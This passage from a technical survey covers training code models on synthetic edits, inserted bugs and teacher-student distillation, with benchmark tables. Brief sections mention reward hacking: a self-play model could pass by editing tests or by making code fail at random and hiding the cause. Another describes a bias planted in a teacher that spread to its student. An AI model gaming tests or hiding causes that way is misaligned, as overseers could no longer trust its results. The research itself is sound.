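Repetition may also have contributed to the difference. Both versions of each model trained for the same number of steps, equal to ten passes over the whole-program dataset. The edit dataset had five sequences per program, so the edit-trained models saw each exact sequence only about twice. Repeated passes narrowed a model's output in the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, and could have done the same to the whole-program models here. Piterbarg and colleagues partly guarded against this by saving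 checkpoints of each model during training and reporting the best one.

### Removing the linter

To test whether the linter matters, the researchers made a second dataset by deleting random groups of lines, even if the remaining code no longer worked. It had as many sequences as the LintSeq dataset and almost the same number of edits per sequence, so neither repetition nor the number of steps can explain a difference between the two.

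The 150-million-parameter model's pass@1 on HumanEval was 4.5% with random edits and 6.4% with LintSeq edits. These scores are lower than those in the first table because this test used high temperatures. On MBPP, pass@1 was 6.5% with random edits and 8.6% with LintSeq edits, but pass@50 was almost the same, at 34.4% and 35.1%. So on MBPP the linter mainly helped the model succeed in fewer attempts.

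Cleaner code doesn't explain LintSeq's advantage over training on whole programs. On HumanEval, more of the LintSeq models' programs passed the tests, but more of them also contained linter errors.

### The cost and limits of insertions

Writing a program as edits takes more tokens because each edit needs a separator and a header with its position and length, and each inserted line needs a plus sign. The four-line example would need two headers and four plus signs. At worst, the extra text grows in proportion to the number of lines.

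Piterbarg and colleagues therefore also compared the models at equal computation. They calculated each total by multiplying the estimated computation per token by the average answer length, the number of attempts and the number of problems. The edit-trained models still solved more problems for the same computation when they had many attempts.

A more basic limit of LintSeq for training models to edit code is that every step inserts a line from the finished program, so the model never sees a deletion or a correction. The researchers suggest mixing in human commits to teach these. Their results show that edits can be a good format for writing new programs, but they don't show that synthetic edits can replace human commits for teaching a model to change existing programs.

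### How NextCoder's examples are made

The NextCoder project at Microsoft generated deletions and corrections as well. Aggarwal and colleagues used two teachers, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Each request included a seed snippet and specified whether to write a function, a class or a whole file, and which weaknesses to include, such as bugs, slow code or security problems. The researchers asked for code that looks as if "written by someone learning or in a hurry" and forbade comments that point out the flaws.

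The teacher also listed the flaws separately and used the list to write the corrected version and an explanation of the changes. It then wrote the instruction in four styles: detailed, concise, human and conversational. A detailed instruction may name the exact function to change, while a human-style one is an informal sentence or two without technical detail.

After the teacher graded the results, about 127,000 examples in eight programming languages remained. Three experienced developers rated 100 of the Python examples and gave the corrected code an average of 4.83 out of 5. These ratings are opinions rather than test results, and one example with a middling rating contained date-handling code that would crash when run.

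### Synthetic edits against commits

Aggarwal and colleagues compared their synthetic edits with CommitPackFT by fine-tuning DeepSeekCoder-6.7B on each. They used three tests of code editing:

- HumanEvalFix has 164 short functions with bugs that people put in by hand.
- CanItEdit, from *Can It Edit?*, has 105 editing problems, each with a brief and a detailed instruction, for a total of 210 tasks.
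- Aider, named after a coding tool, has 133 small Python exercises. A model gets a second attempt if the first one fails.

The table also includes the original model and a version trained on both datasets together.

| Training data | HumanEvalFix | CanItEdit | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 |
| Commits | 59.8 | 37.6 | 21.1 |
| Synthetic edits | 68.3 | 41.4 | 33.8 |
| Both | 65.2 | 41.4 | 30.8 |

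Training on synthetic edits beat training on commits on all three tests, by 14 problems on HumanEvalFix, 8 on CanItEdit and 17 on Aider. But both kinds of training lowered the original model's scores on HumanEvalFix and Aider. Adding the commits to the synthetic edits lowered those two scores by another four or five problems each.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the edits, because several other differences could have helped the model trained on synthetic data. Both datasets had about 127,000 examples, but the synthetic ones contained 228 million tokens and the commits 29 million, so the average synthetic example was about eight times as long. The commits were mostly in JavaScript and Python, while the synthetic data was spread evenly over eight languages. The synthetic instructions were written to match the changes, and GPT-4o is much better at programming than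 DeepSeekCoder-6.7B.

One way to separate them would be to keep the human changes but have a model write new instructions. *SWE-Edit* (2026) does this with 3,500 examples from GitHub pull requests (proposed changes that other programmers review), for which GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions. However, it uses the examples for reinforcement learning and doesn't compare them with fully synthetic edits. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) uses no synthetic instructions. It pairs each pull request with the description of the problem it was meant to solve, which people had often already written.

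### SeleKT

To explain why edit training made their models worse, Aggarwal and colleagues point to forgetting, the loss of earlier skills through narrow training. Their remedy, SeleKT, limits how many weights can end up different from the original model:

1. Train all the weights in the ordinary way for one pass over the data.
2. Subtract the original weights from the new ones to find how much each weight has changed.
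3. Keep the largest 5% of these changes, whether positive or negative, and reset every other weight to its original value.
4. Repeat for the next pass, always comparing with the original model.

In symbols, with θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the current ones, step 3 is

θ ← θ₀ + γ ⊙ (θ − θ₀)

where γ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which changes to keep, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If four weights have changed by 0.02, −0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 and the rule keeps one in four, only the second change survives. A weight that goes back to its original value can still change enough in a later pass to be kept. SeleKT limits the number of changed weights but not the size of each change.

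The researchers compared SeleKT with plain fine-tuning, LoRA and TIES, which merges the fine-tuned model with the original. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the synthetic edits and commits together, and used HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to test whether it could still write new programs.

| Method | HumanEvalFix | CanItEdit | Aider | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 48.1 | 59.4 | 85.4 | 72.5 |
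| Plain fine-tuning | 70.1 | 36.7 | 48.9 | 79.3 | 67.2 |
| LoRA | 70.7 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 70.9 |
| TIES | 79.5 | 47.0 | 60.2 | 82.3 | 71.7 |
| SeleKT | 81.1 | 50.5 | 65.7 | 84.8 | 72.0 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered every score, but SeleKT raised all three editing scores and left the other two almost unchanged. The results were similar for larger models from the same family. For the 14-billion-parameter model, plain fine-tuning cut the Aider score from 66.9% to 36.8%, while SeleKT raised it to 72.2%.

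### Forgetting or bad data

The Qwen models trained on the same examples under every method, so bad data alone can't explain the losses. If the model had learned mainly wrong habits from the edits, keeping the largest weight changes should not have improved its editing. The examples evidently contained something useful, but plain fine-tuning on them also did harm.

Much of that harm came from the training settings. In an appendix, Aggarwal and colleagues report tuning plain fine-tuning more carefully, with learning rates at most half the original, so that each step changed the weights less. This raised the CanItEdit score from 36.7% to 46.2%, four problems below the original model's score. HumanEvalFix rose to 78.6%, above the original model's score, but Aider, at 52.6%, was still about seven points below. Tuned plain fine-tuning therefore caused much less forgetting than the main comparison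 suggests, though it didn't match SeleKT.

The timing of SeleKT's weight resets matters as much as its limit on how many weights change. When SeleKT kept the largest 20% of changes instead of 5%, CanItEdit fell from 50.5% to 45.7% and Aider from 65.7% to 53.4%, as the forgetting explanation predicts. Keeping the 5% limit but resetting the weights ten times per pass lowered CanItEdit to 37.1%, about as low as with untuned plain fine-tuning. Resetting only once, at the end of training, gave 50.0% on CanItEdit but 53.2% on Aider. The theory behind SeleKT doesn't explain why resetting once per pass works best. These comparisons use the same benchmarks as the main results, so the chosen settings may suit those benchmarks particularly well.

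Other experiments also support the forgetting explanation, because edit data tends to help models that have less to forget. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B comes in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an instruct version, which can already follow requests. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the instruct version on commits, its HumanEvalFix score fell by 11.5 points. Zi and colleagues trained the base version on filtered commits, and its score rose from 39% to 45%. The two commit datasets differ, but they come from overlapping sources.

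In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on editing data also improved the base models. It raised the average score over five tests from 48.7% to 57.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 35.4% to 52.2% for DeepSeekCoder-6.7B. The one clear exception was HumanEvalFix, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly improved and the 14-billion-parameter one lost a point.

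Data quality still matters. DeepSeekCoder's instruct version lost less performance with synthetic edits than with commits, even though the synthetic set was much longer and gave the model more text to overfit. The published comparison of methods uses only a mixture of the two sources. Training with SeleKT on each source separately would show more directly how they compare when forgetting is controlled.

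A simpler way to limit forgetting is to mix ordinary coding examples into the training data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Code Editing*, trained small models to merge a larger model's rough sketch of a change into a complete file. They then added an equal amount of general programming data. The 7-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at exact merging, but together with DeepSeek-V3 it solved 53.3% of problems within two attempts on a multilingual version of Aider, up from 51.1%. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the share rose from 30.2% to 38.7%. The added examples also made the training set larger, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

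### Edits that people and agents made together

Since 2025, public repositories have contained edits that fall between human commits and purely synthetic data. Coding agents, models that can plan and carry out changes across a project, often sign their work. Zi and colleagues used these signatures to collect about 1.9 million changes by Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor Agent from April to early October 2025. A person asked for each change and may have revised it before saving it. Failed attempts probably never reached GitHub, so the data has passed through a human filter of unknown strictness.

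The agents' messages are much more detailed, with a median of 383 characters compared with 43 in CommitPackFT. Their changes are also larger, with a median of 81 lines compared with 4. This is partly because CommitPackFT only includes commits that change one file, but the researchers report that agents' changes are more complex even per file.

They fine-tuned four base models on about 119,000 of these changes to Python projects and compared them with models trained on EditCoder, the human commit data from *Can It Edit?*. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

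| Model | Test | Original | Human commits | Agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | HumanEvalFix | 19 | 20 | 32 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | CanItEdit | 11 | 29 | 32 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | HumanEvalFix | 39 | 45 | 50 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | CanItEdit | 30 | 42 | 43 |
| CodeLlama-7B | HumanEvalFix | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| CodeLlama-7B | CanItEdit | 21 | 29 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HumanEvalFix | 34 | 33 | 34 |
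| Qwen3-1.7B | CanItEdit | 9 | 10 | 9 |

On HumanEvalFix, three of the four models scored 5 to 12 points higher when trained on agent changes than on human commits. On CanItEdit, the difference for the same three models was only 1 to 3 points, so human commits were nearly as good for teaching models to follow editing instructions. Neither dataset helped Qwen3-1.7B, the newest of the four. Newer models may already have learned from similar material in pretraining, but one model is too few to tell.

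The agent data was also larger. Zi and colleagues count about 44,000 items in the earlier commit dataset, and both DeepSeekCoder models made three passes over the agent data, so they got more training than they would have in a comparison of equal-sized datasets. The experiment shows that agents' changes make useful training data, but it can't show whether an agent's change is more useful for training than a person's change of the same size with an equally clear message.

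### The effect of format

The format of an edit in the training data can affect a model's score more than whether a human or an agent made the edit. Zi and colleagues prepared the same agent changes in two formats. One showed the old and new code around each change and left out the rest of the file. The other used search-and-replace blocks. With the first format, the smaller DeepSeekCoder scored 29% on HumanEvalFix and the larger scored 52%. With the second, they scored 22% and 36%. For the larger model, that 16-point gap is three times the gap between training on human commits and training on agent changes.

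Cheng and colleagues found even bigger effects with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They trained it on the same edits in several formats and averaged the scores over five tests:

| Format of the answer | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Line-numbered diff, changed lines only | 14.1 |
| Line-numbered diff with surrounding lines | 33.2 |
| Diff located by surrounding text instead of line numbers | 54.4 |
| Rewritten functions | 57.3 |
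| Whole file | 57.1 |

Models often get line numbers wrong, and one wrong number can put a correct change in the wrong place. Adding line numbers to the input code helped but did not close the gap. Rewriting a complete function requires no line numbers, and the output resembles the code that models see in pretraining.

This seems to conflict with LintSeq, whose diffs contain line numbers, but the difference in tasks may explain the discrepancy. A LintSeq model writes a short program from an empty file, so it has produced all the earlier lines itself, while Cheng and colleagues' models had to find the right place in code they were given. Neither study tested the other's task.

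### Mixing the two sources

Model developers increasingly train on both synthetic edits and human commits. Aggarwal and colleagues kept CommitPackFT in their final training set because it represents real programmers' work, even though synthetic edits had done better in their comparison. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained with SeleKT on a random quarter of the mixture, scored 80.2% on HumanEvalFix, almost the same as with the full set. Additional data helped more on Aider, where the score rose from 60.9% to 65.7%.

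Wang, Yang and colleagues combined about 74,000 edits from commits with about 45,000 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for real files. They kept the two kinds separate in their test set. The table shows the share of merged files that exactly matched the expected result.

| Model | Synthetic edits, before and after training | Commits, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 15.4 → 62.0 | 0 → 30.1 |
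| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.4 → 76.2 | 26.3 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.3 → 78.4 | 40.2 → 66.3 |

Every model did worse on the human commits than on the synthetic edits, both before and after training. A developer who tested only on synthetic edits would have greatly overestimated how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model handled the commits. This doesn't mean that human edits are always harder, because the researchers kept only commits with at least ten separate changes and applied no such rule to the synthetic edits. They also trained only on the combined data, so the results don't show how much each source contributed.

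Large collections of commits are still useful for training. *Diff Diffusion* (October 2026) describes a model trained first on 87 billion tokens of commit diffs in six languages, then on 30 million selected examples of next edits. Moving from a large, noisy dataset to cleaner examples resembles the usual division between pretraining and fine-tuning, and it lets developers benefit from both kinds of data.

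### Variety over several rounds

Each of these experiments trained on a fixed set of edits. None used the trained model to write edits for another round of training, so they don't measure whether edits become more alike over several rounds. For a single round, the main evidence on variety is LintSeq's pass@k results, which concern writing new programs rather than changing existing ones. NextCoder's seeds and instruction styles were meant to vary the training data, but Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether the trained model's edits were correct, not how much they differed.

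The measures used for whole programs would need adjusting for edits. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical software update changes only about 15% of the code. Two edited versions of the same file could be 85% identical even if their changed parts had nothing in common, so a similarity score for complete files would hide most of the variation. A better evaluation would give the model from each round the same files and requests, then count the distinct correct changes. It could also record the size of each change and how often the model deletes code instead of adding more, since these could drift while the edits still pass every test.

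## Experiments that train software agents on deliberately inserted bugs

NextCoder's teacher model wrote both the flawed program and its repair, and no test confirmed either one. Developers who train software agents usually start instead from a real project that works. They use a model or a rule to insert a bug, then run the project's own tests to confirm that the bug breaks something. A teacher agent tries to repair it, and if the tests pass again, the student trains on a record of everything the teacher did. Both the bug and the repair session are therefore synthetic.

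### One bug from start to finish

*SWE-smith*, a 2025 project from Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, set the pattern for much of this work. Suppose a project contains a function that works out how many pages a list needs, and a model makes this invented change:

```diff
 def page_count(items, size):
-    return (items + size - 1) // size
+    return items // size + 1
```

1. The test suite runs on the changed project. Eleven items on pages of five still give three pages, but ten items now also give three instead of two. A test that expects two fails, so the bug qualifies. If every test had passed, the change would be useless and the developers would discard it.
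2. A model reads the change, the failing test and its output, and writes a report like one a user might file: "An empty page appears at the end of my list."
3. The teacher gets the broken project and the report, but not the change. It searches the files, writes a script to reproduce the problem, edits the function and submits its repair.
4. The tests run again. If they pass, the whole session becomes a training example, including the teacher's comments, commands and edits.

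People wrote the tests, so the expected outputs don't depend on a model's guess, as they did in the experiments with generated tests.

### SWE-smith's ways of breaking code

Real bugs are expensive to collect because each one needs a working installation of the project as it was when the bug was present. Yang and colleagues install each project once and then insert many bugs into it. They made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work, although the $1,360 covers written reports for only 10,000 of the bugs.

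Five methods were used to insert the bugs. In the first, a model is asked to write a bug. In the second, a model rewrites a function from its header and description without being told to make mistakes. In the third, a rule makes a change such as removing a condition or switching an operator. In the fourth, a model undoes an old pull request, which brings back the problem it had fixed. The fifth combines several of these bugs.

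To compare four of the methods, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to repair 1,000 bugs of each kind. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 507 successful sessions per kind and tested it on the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Attempts that broke a test | Tasks made | Median lines changed | Issues the student solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked for a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 | 5.7% ± 1.5 |
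| Model rewrites a function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 | 8.8% ± 1.7 |
| Rule | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 | 8.6% ± 1.8 |
| Undone pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 | 9.2% ± 1.7 |
| Combination | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 | not tested |

Training on bugs made by undoing pull requests gave the best results, but solved only three more issues than training on bugs made by a free, automatic rule. Bugs that a model made on request were clearly the least useful. Claude also repaired these bugs most often, but a separate test doesn't support the explanation that they were less useful because they were too easy. Student models trained on four sets of increasing difficulty scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no consistent trend.

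Yang and colleagues trained their main model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 5,016 sessions, which raised its score by 33.4 points to 40.2%. They used at most three sessions per bug because repeated examples of easily solved bugs made the trained model worse.

### Bugs that arise while adding a feature

Programmers rarely break code on purpose. So in *BugPilot*, a Microsoft-led project, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to add a feature to a codebase without breaking anything. If the change made an existing test fail, they counted it as a bug. For comparison, they also told the agent to insert bugs deliberately.

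The table compares both kinds with SWE-smith and with R2E-Gym, a dataset made by reverting human commits. The last column shows a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs, after training on about 1,200 extra sessions from each source. The model scored 49.9% before this extra training.

| Source of bugs | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | Solved by GPT-5 | Files changed per bug | Student's score |
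|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted human commits | 63.5% | 68.7% | 2.6 | 50.7% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 1.2 | 50.5% |
| Agent told to insert a bug | 54.6% | 67.8% | 1.3 | 49.9% |
| Agent adding a feature | 41.4% | 53.4% | 4.2 | 51.9% |

Feature bugs were the hardest for both of these models, though GPT-4o did worse on the deliberate ones. Feature bugs also improved the student's score the most per training example, but their lead over the other sources was only 6 to 10 issues out of 500. With a 14-billion-parameter student, the same extra training lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Training on all the sources except the deliberate bugs gave the best results, 54.6% for the larger student and 45.3% for the smaller.

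Sonwane and colleagues also had a model sort the bugs into ten types. Feature bugs were spread most evenly across the types, while SWE-smith's were mostly faulty logic and the deliberate ones mostly involved shared or wrongly copied data. The agent that wrote the deliberate bugs may have been following its prompt, which offered five suggestions, all involving shared or changeable data.

Feature bugs are the least realistic in size. The average change was 4,376 tokens long, compared with 394 in SWE-bench Verified, although about half of the added lines were documentation.

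Some of the inserted changes are hardly bugs. In one example, the agent added a "technology" category to Faker, a library that generates fake data. This broke an existing test that compared the library's categories with a fixed list, and a model then wrote a bug report about the unexpected category. A repair could pass the test by deleting the new feature. In another example, the failing test's message, "congrats, you improved a contrast!", suggests that the change was an improvement.

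### One model that breaks and repairs code

In self-play, a single model learns both to insert bugs and to fix them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, gave a 32-billion-parameter model working projects with no bug reports or instructions for running the tests. In one role, the model works out how to test the project, inserts a bug, and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. In the other, it receives the removed tests as a description of what the code should do and tries to fix the bug. Failed repairs can become new bugs for the model to fix.

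Reinforcement learning improves both roles. The repairer earns a reward when all the tests pass. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for a bug is

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it repairs in four of eight earns 0.1. The model should therefore learn to make bugs that are hard but possible to fix.

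Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 harder issues. Throughout training, the model scored higher with self-play than with reinforcement learning on human-written issues and tests. Wei, Sun and colleagues estimate the evaluation noise at about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The results depended on how the model was told to break code. When the researchers only asked for bugs, it ended up making one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and this gave the weakest results. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and alternating that with undoing changes from the project's history worked best. Rewarding every valid bug equally did almost as well as the more elaborate reward. Training the model only to repair a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play worked less well than letting it keep making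 new ones.

### Drift and narrowing during self-play

Wei, Sun and colleagues also explain why self-play could eventually stall. A model rewarded for difficulty can find one kind of problem and keep making it harder, so the repairer practises one skill and learns little else. They recommend keeping self-play short and tied to a wide range of real code. The argument is theoretical, and their own runs lasted only 150 steps.

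In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) observed a related problem in a 7-billion-parameter model that broke and repaired single Python functions. Its ability to fix realistic bugs improved early in training and then declined, most of all on bugs that people had introduced, while its ability to fix its own bugs kept improving. Tests can confirm that a change breaks a program, but they do not train the model to make bugs that resemble real ones.

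The remedy uses 900 reference bugs. The model receives extra reward when its bugs have embeddings close to those of the reference bugs, and it also trains on repairing the reference bugs. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed for 127 new tasks, each with four versions of the bug.

| Training | Human bugs | Model errors edited by people | Qwen 7B errors | gpt-oss-20b errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
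| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| With human references | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| With model-made references | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| With all four kinds | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

The gains on human bugs are small, at most about five tasks. The reference bugs also came from the same four sources as the test bugs, so a developer who doesn't know what bugs to expect might gain less. The "human" bugs were also deliberate, since annotators made them by breaking correct programs. The experiment is good evidence of drift, but it measured similarity to a reference set, which doesn't show how varied the model's bugs were.

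*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) followed self-play over several rounds, running Meta's method and several others on a 9-billion-parameter model with 12,000 new tasks per round. The paper's own method summarizes the model's past repair sessions into a list of strengths and weaknesses, then generates bugs that target the weaknesses. R-Zero, designed for reasoning problems, rewards answers that agree with the majority. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

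| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 42.6 | 43.2 | 42.0 | 41.8 | – | – |
| Meta's self-play | 42.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 |
| Socratic-SWE | 42.6 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 52.0 |

Neither of the two better methods collapsed, but by the fifth round both had almost stopped improving. Xiao and colleagues blame the fixed set of projects, which they think yields increasingly redundant bugs. That is plausible, but the model may also have been approaching the limit for its size.

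*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) gives more direct evidence that many generated bugs are no use for training. The reinforcement learning in these experiments compares several attempts at the same bug and favours the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a bug if all the attempts succeed or all fail. The paper examined 63 generated bugs, with four attempts at each. The model never repaired 47 of them and always repaired 3. Only the other 13 (21%) were useful for this kind of training, and they came mostly from a few of the original issues, so a large set of bugs can offer much less variety than its size suggests.

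Liang and colleagues add a teacher to address this. When the student always fails to fix a bug and the teacher fixes it in at least two of four attempts, the student first imitates the teacher's repairs. It then returns to reinforcement learning on bugs it can sometimes fix. After this training, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters solved 31.7% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7%. Ordinary self-play reached 29.1%, and self-play that used the same teacher in a simpler way reached 29.9%. These are averages of three runs that typically varied by a little over a point.

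A 9-billion-parameter teacher helped the student even though it solved slightly fewer issues overall than the student did before training, because it could repair some bugs that the student could not.

Starting from more issues improved scores on tasks similar to the training tasks, but not on different ones. Increasing the number of source issues from 101 to 1,000 raised the best SWE-bench Pro score from 32.0% to 33.3%, while the score on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

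### Inserted bugs compared with real issues

Studies have found conflicting results on whether real issues make better training data than inserted bugs. SWE-smith's student model, trained on 500 sessions, scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 8.2 points more than a model trained on a similar number from SWE-Gym, a collection of real issues. But the two projects used different agent software, which can change scores considerably.

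*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) repeated the comparison with the same training setup for both datasets. SWE-smith did slightly worse than SWE-Gym despite having many more tasks, and the paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective. A slight difference between two datasets from different projects is weak evidence for such a general claim. In BugPilot's equal-sized comparison, training on reverted human commits led to only one more solved issue than training on SWE-smith.

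Real data has nevertheless produced some of the strongest results. In the same 2026 paper, training on a large new collection of real tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. That is far above SWE-smith's 40.2%, but the starting models and the amount of training differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of real bugs.

Developers can combine real and inserted bugs. *SWE-Lego* (2026) kept the set of projects fixed and added inserted bugs to the real ones. As it added more, it collected more successful teacher sessions and the student solved more issues. This shows that inserted bugs are a useful supplement, though it doesn't show how they compare with an equal number of extra real ones. A survey, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), reports that recent work tends to mix the two because inserted bugs are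 easier to produce but less like the bugs users report.

Another compromise is to base new bugs on old human fixes. Bugs made by undoing pull requests did best in SWE-smith's comparison, and using project history helped Meta's self-play. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work backwards from historical fixes to create new issues. They found these issues more varied, more realistic and harder for agents than those from other synthetic methods.

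### What a passing repair leaves open

A repair usually counts as successful if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. This is stronger evidence than a model's opinion, but a wrong repair can still pass weak tests, as in the filtering experiments. For example, if the tests for `page_count` use only pages of five items, a repair that always divides by five will pass. Gaps in the tests also affect which bugs enter the data. If no test covers a function, no test fails when it breaks, so the training bugs come from the better-tested parts of each project.

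Self-play adds a further risk because the model that makes the bug also chooses and changes the tests. Meta's system restores the original test files before it judges a repair, so the repairer cannot pass by editing them. It also restores each changed file on its own to check that it contributes to the bug. But Wei, Sun and colleagues point out that a capable enough model could still earn high rewards by making code fail at random and hiding the cause.

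The tests check only the teacher's final repair, but the student learns to imitate the whole session. Yang and colleagues tried bug reports that included the failing test, which gave the teacher less reason to write its own script to reproduce the bug. The student trained on those sessions tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 test issues, compared with 379 for a student trained with ordinary reports. Its score was only slightly lower, at 7.3% compared with 7.7%, so most of the change in behavior would not have been visible from the score alone.

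A model that fixes more bugs can still produce worse training data. GPT-5 fixed more of BugPilot's bugs than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but a student model trained on GPT-5's successful sessions scored 31.4%, while one trained on Claude's scored 49.9%. On the bugs used for this training, Claude wrote more than 30 comments per session alongside its actions, and GPT-5 wrote fewer than one. Sonwane and colleagues think the student needs those comments to learn why each action makes sense, but they didn't test this by removing the comments from Claude's sessions.

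Student models also develop faults that their teachers mostly lack. SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model repeated the same type of command at least ten times in a row in more than a quarter of its sessions, usually while paging through a file. Its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in fewer than 4%. The student failed in 89% of the sessions with such a run, but simple measures to interrupt the repetition didn't help it solve more issues.

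## Experiments on errors and hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

SWE-smith's student developed a fault that its teacher mostly lacked, but students also copy their teachers' faults. Some faults, such as security flaws and calls to outdated library functions, are visible in the training data. Habits, such as favoring one library, look harmless in a single program and become noticeable only across many. A student can even pick up a trait from data that contains no sign of it.

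### Security flaws and other visible defects

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code. Ten connect vulnerable training code with vulnerable output, and fourteen connect incorrect or outdated training code with incorrect output. Much of this evidence is indirect. Some papers find the same bad pattern in public code and in a model's output without knowing what the model trained on, and few change one property of the data while holding everything else fixed.

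For *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) collected 4.4 million public Python functions and checked them with Semgrep, a tool that looks for known bad patterns without running the code. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, and about a fifth of those had security flaws. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on all the functions and another on only those with no flagged problems or syntax errors. Each model wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, is approximate.

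| Model | Flagged functions | Syntax errors | HumanEval pass@1 | Security problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.09% | 15.45% | 39% | 5,150 |
| Trained on everything | 5.85% | 7.13% | 51% | 5,030 |
| Trained on cleaned data | 2.16% | 6.68% | 50% | 2,760 |

Cleaning the data removed almost two thirds of the flagged functions and did not significantly change pass@1. Security problems fell by only about 45%, perhaps because the model had already learned some of them in pretraining. The experiment used Semgrep both to select the data and to evaluate the results, so it can't show whether the flaws Semgrep misses also became rarer.

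The model trained on the full dataset did more than copy the flaws in it. It produced flagged functions at a slightly higher rate than the dataset contained them, and the mix of problems was different. Maintainability problems made up about two thirds of the problems in its output, compared with about a fifth in the training data. Many came from leaving the parentheses off a method call, which people rarely do.

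Other experiments gave less consistent results. Improta and colleagues cite work by Cotroneo and colleagues in which a model wrote more vulnerable code as the number of vulnerable examples in its training set increased, though the training sets had fewer than 700 functions. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on vulnerable public code did not significantly increase some dangerous kinds of flaw, including SQL injection.

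Flaws can also increase when the training data contains no code. In *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, fine-tuning on ordinary text made models write more vulnerable code, even when their programs still worked. After eight passes over the text, vulnerabilities rose by 30.9% for Llama models and 24.2% for Qwen models. A rise in flaws after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a student copied them from its teacher. A comparison with training on cleaned data is much better evidence.

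Teacher models have flaws to pass on. *Broken by Default* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 48% to 62% of the programs that seven models wrote for 500 prompts. The rates were 62.4% for GPT-4o and 58.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that wrote NextCoder's examples. These rates depend heavily on the prompts, and *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports averages of 13% to 37% on three other benchmarks.

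None of these studies measured ordinary security flaws in both a teacher and its student, so it is unknown whether distillation increases, decreases or preserves the rate of these flaws. The closest evidence comes from *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), in which researchers planted a bias in a teacher. The bias appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's responses and 76.9% of the student's. Ordinary flaws could therefore also become more common in the student, but a planted bias is more uniform than a teacher's accidental mistakes and may be easier to learn.

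### Outdated library calls

Library developers regularly replace old functions with new ones. The machine-learning library PyTorch replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. They found real functions that called either the old or the new version, cut each one off just before that call, and had seven models continue the code.

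The models used the outdated call 70% to 90% of the time when the surrounding code came from a function that used it, compared with 9% to 18% when it came from one that used the new call. They evidently took cues from the surrounding code. Wang, Huang and colleagues also blame outdated calls in the training data and the models' lack of information about which calls are outdated. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have different rates.

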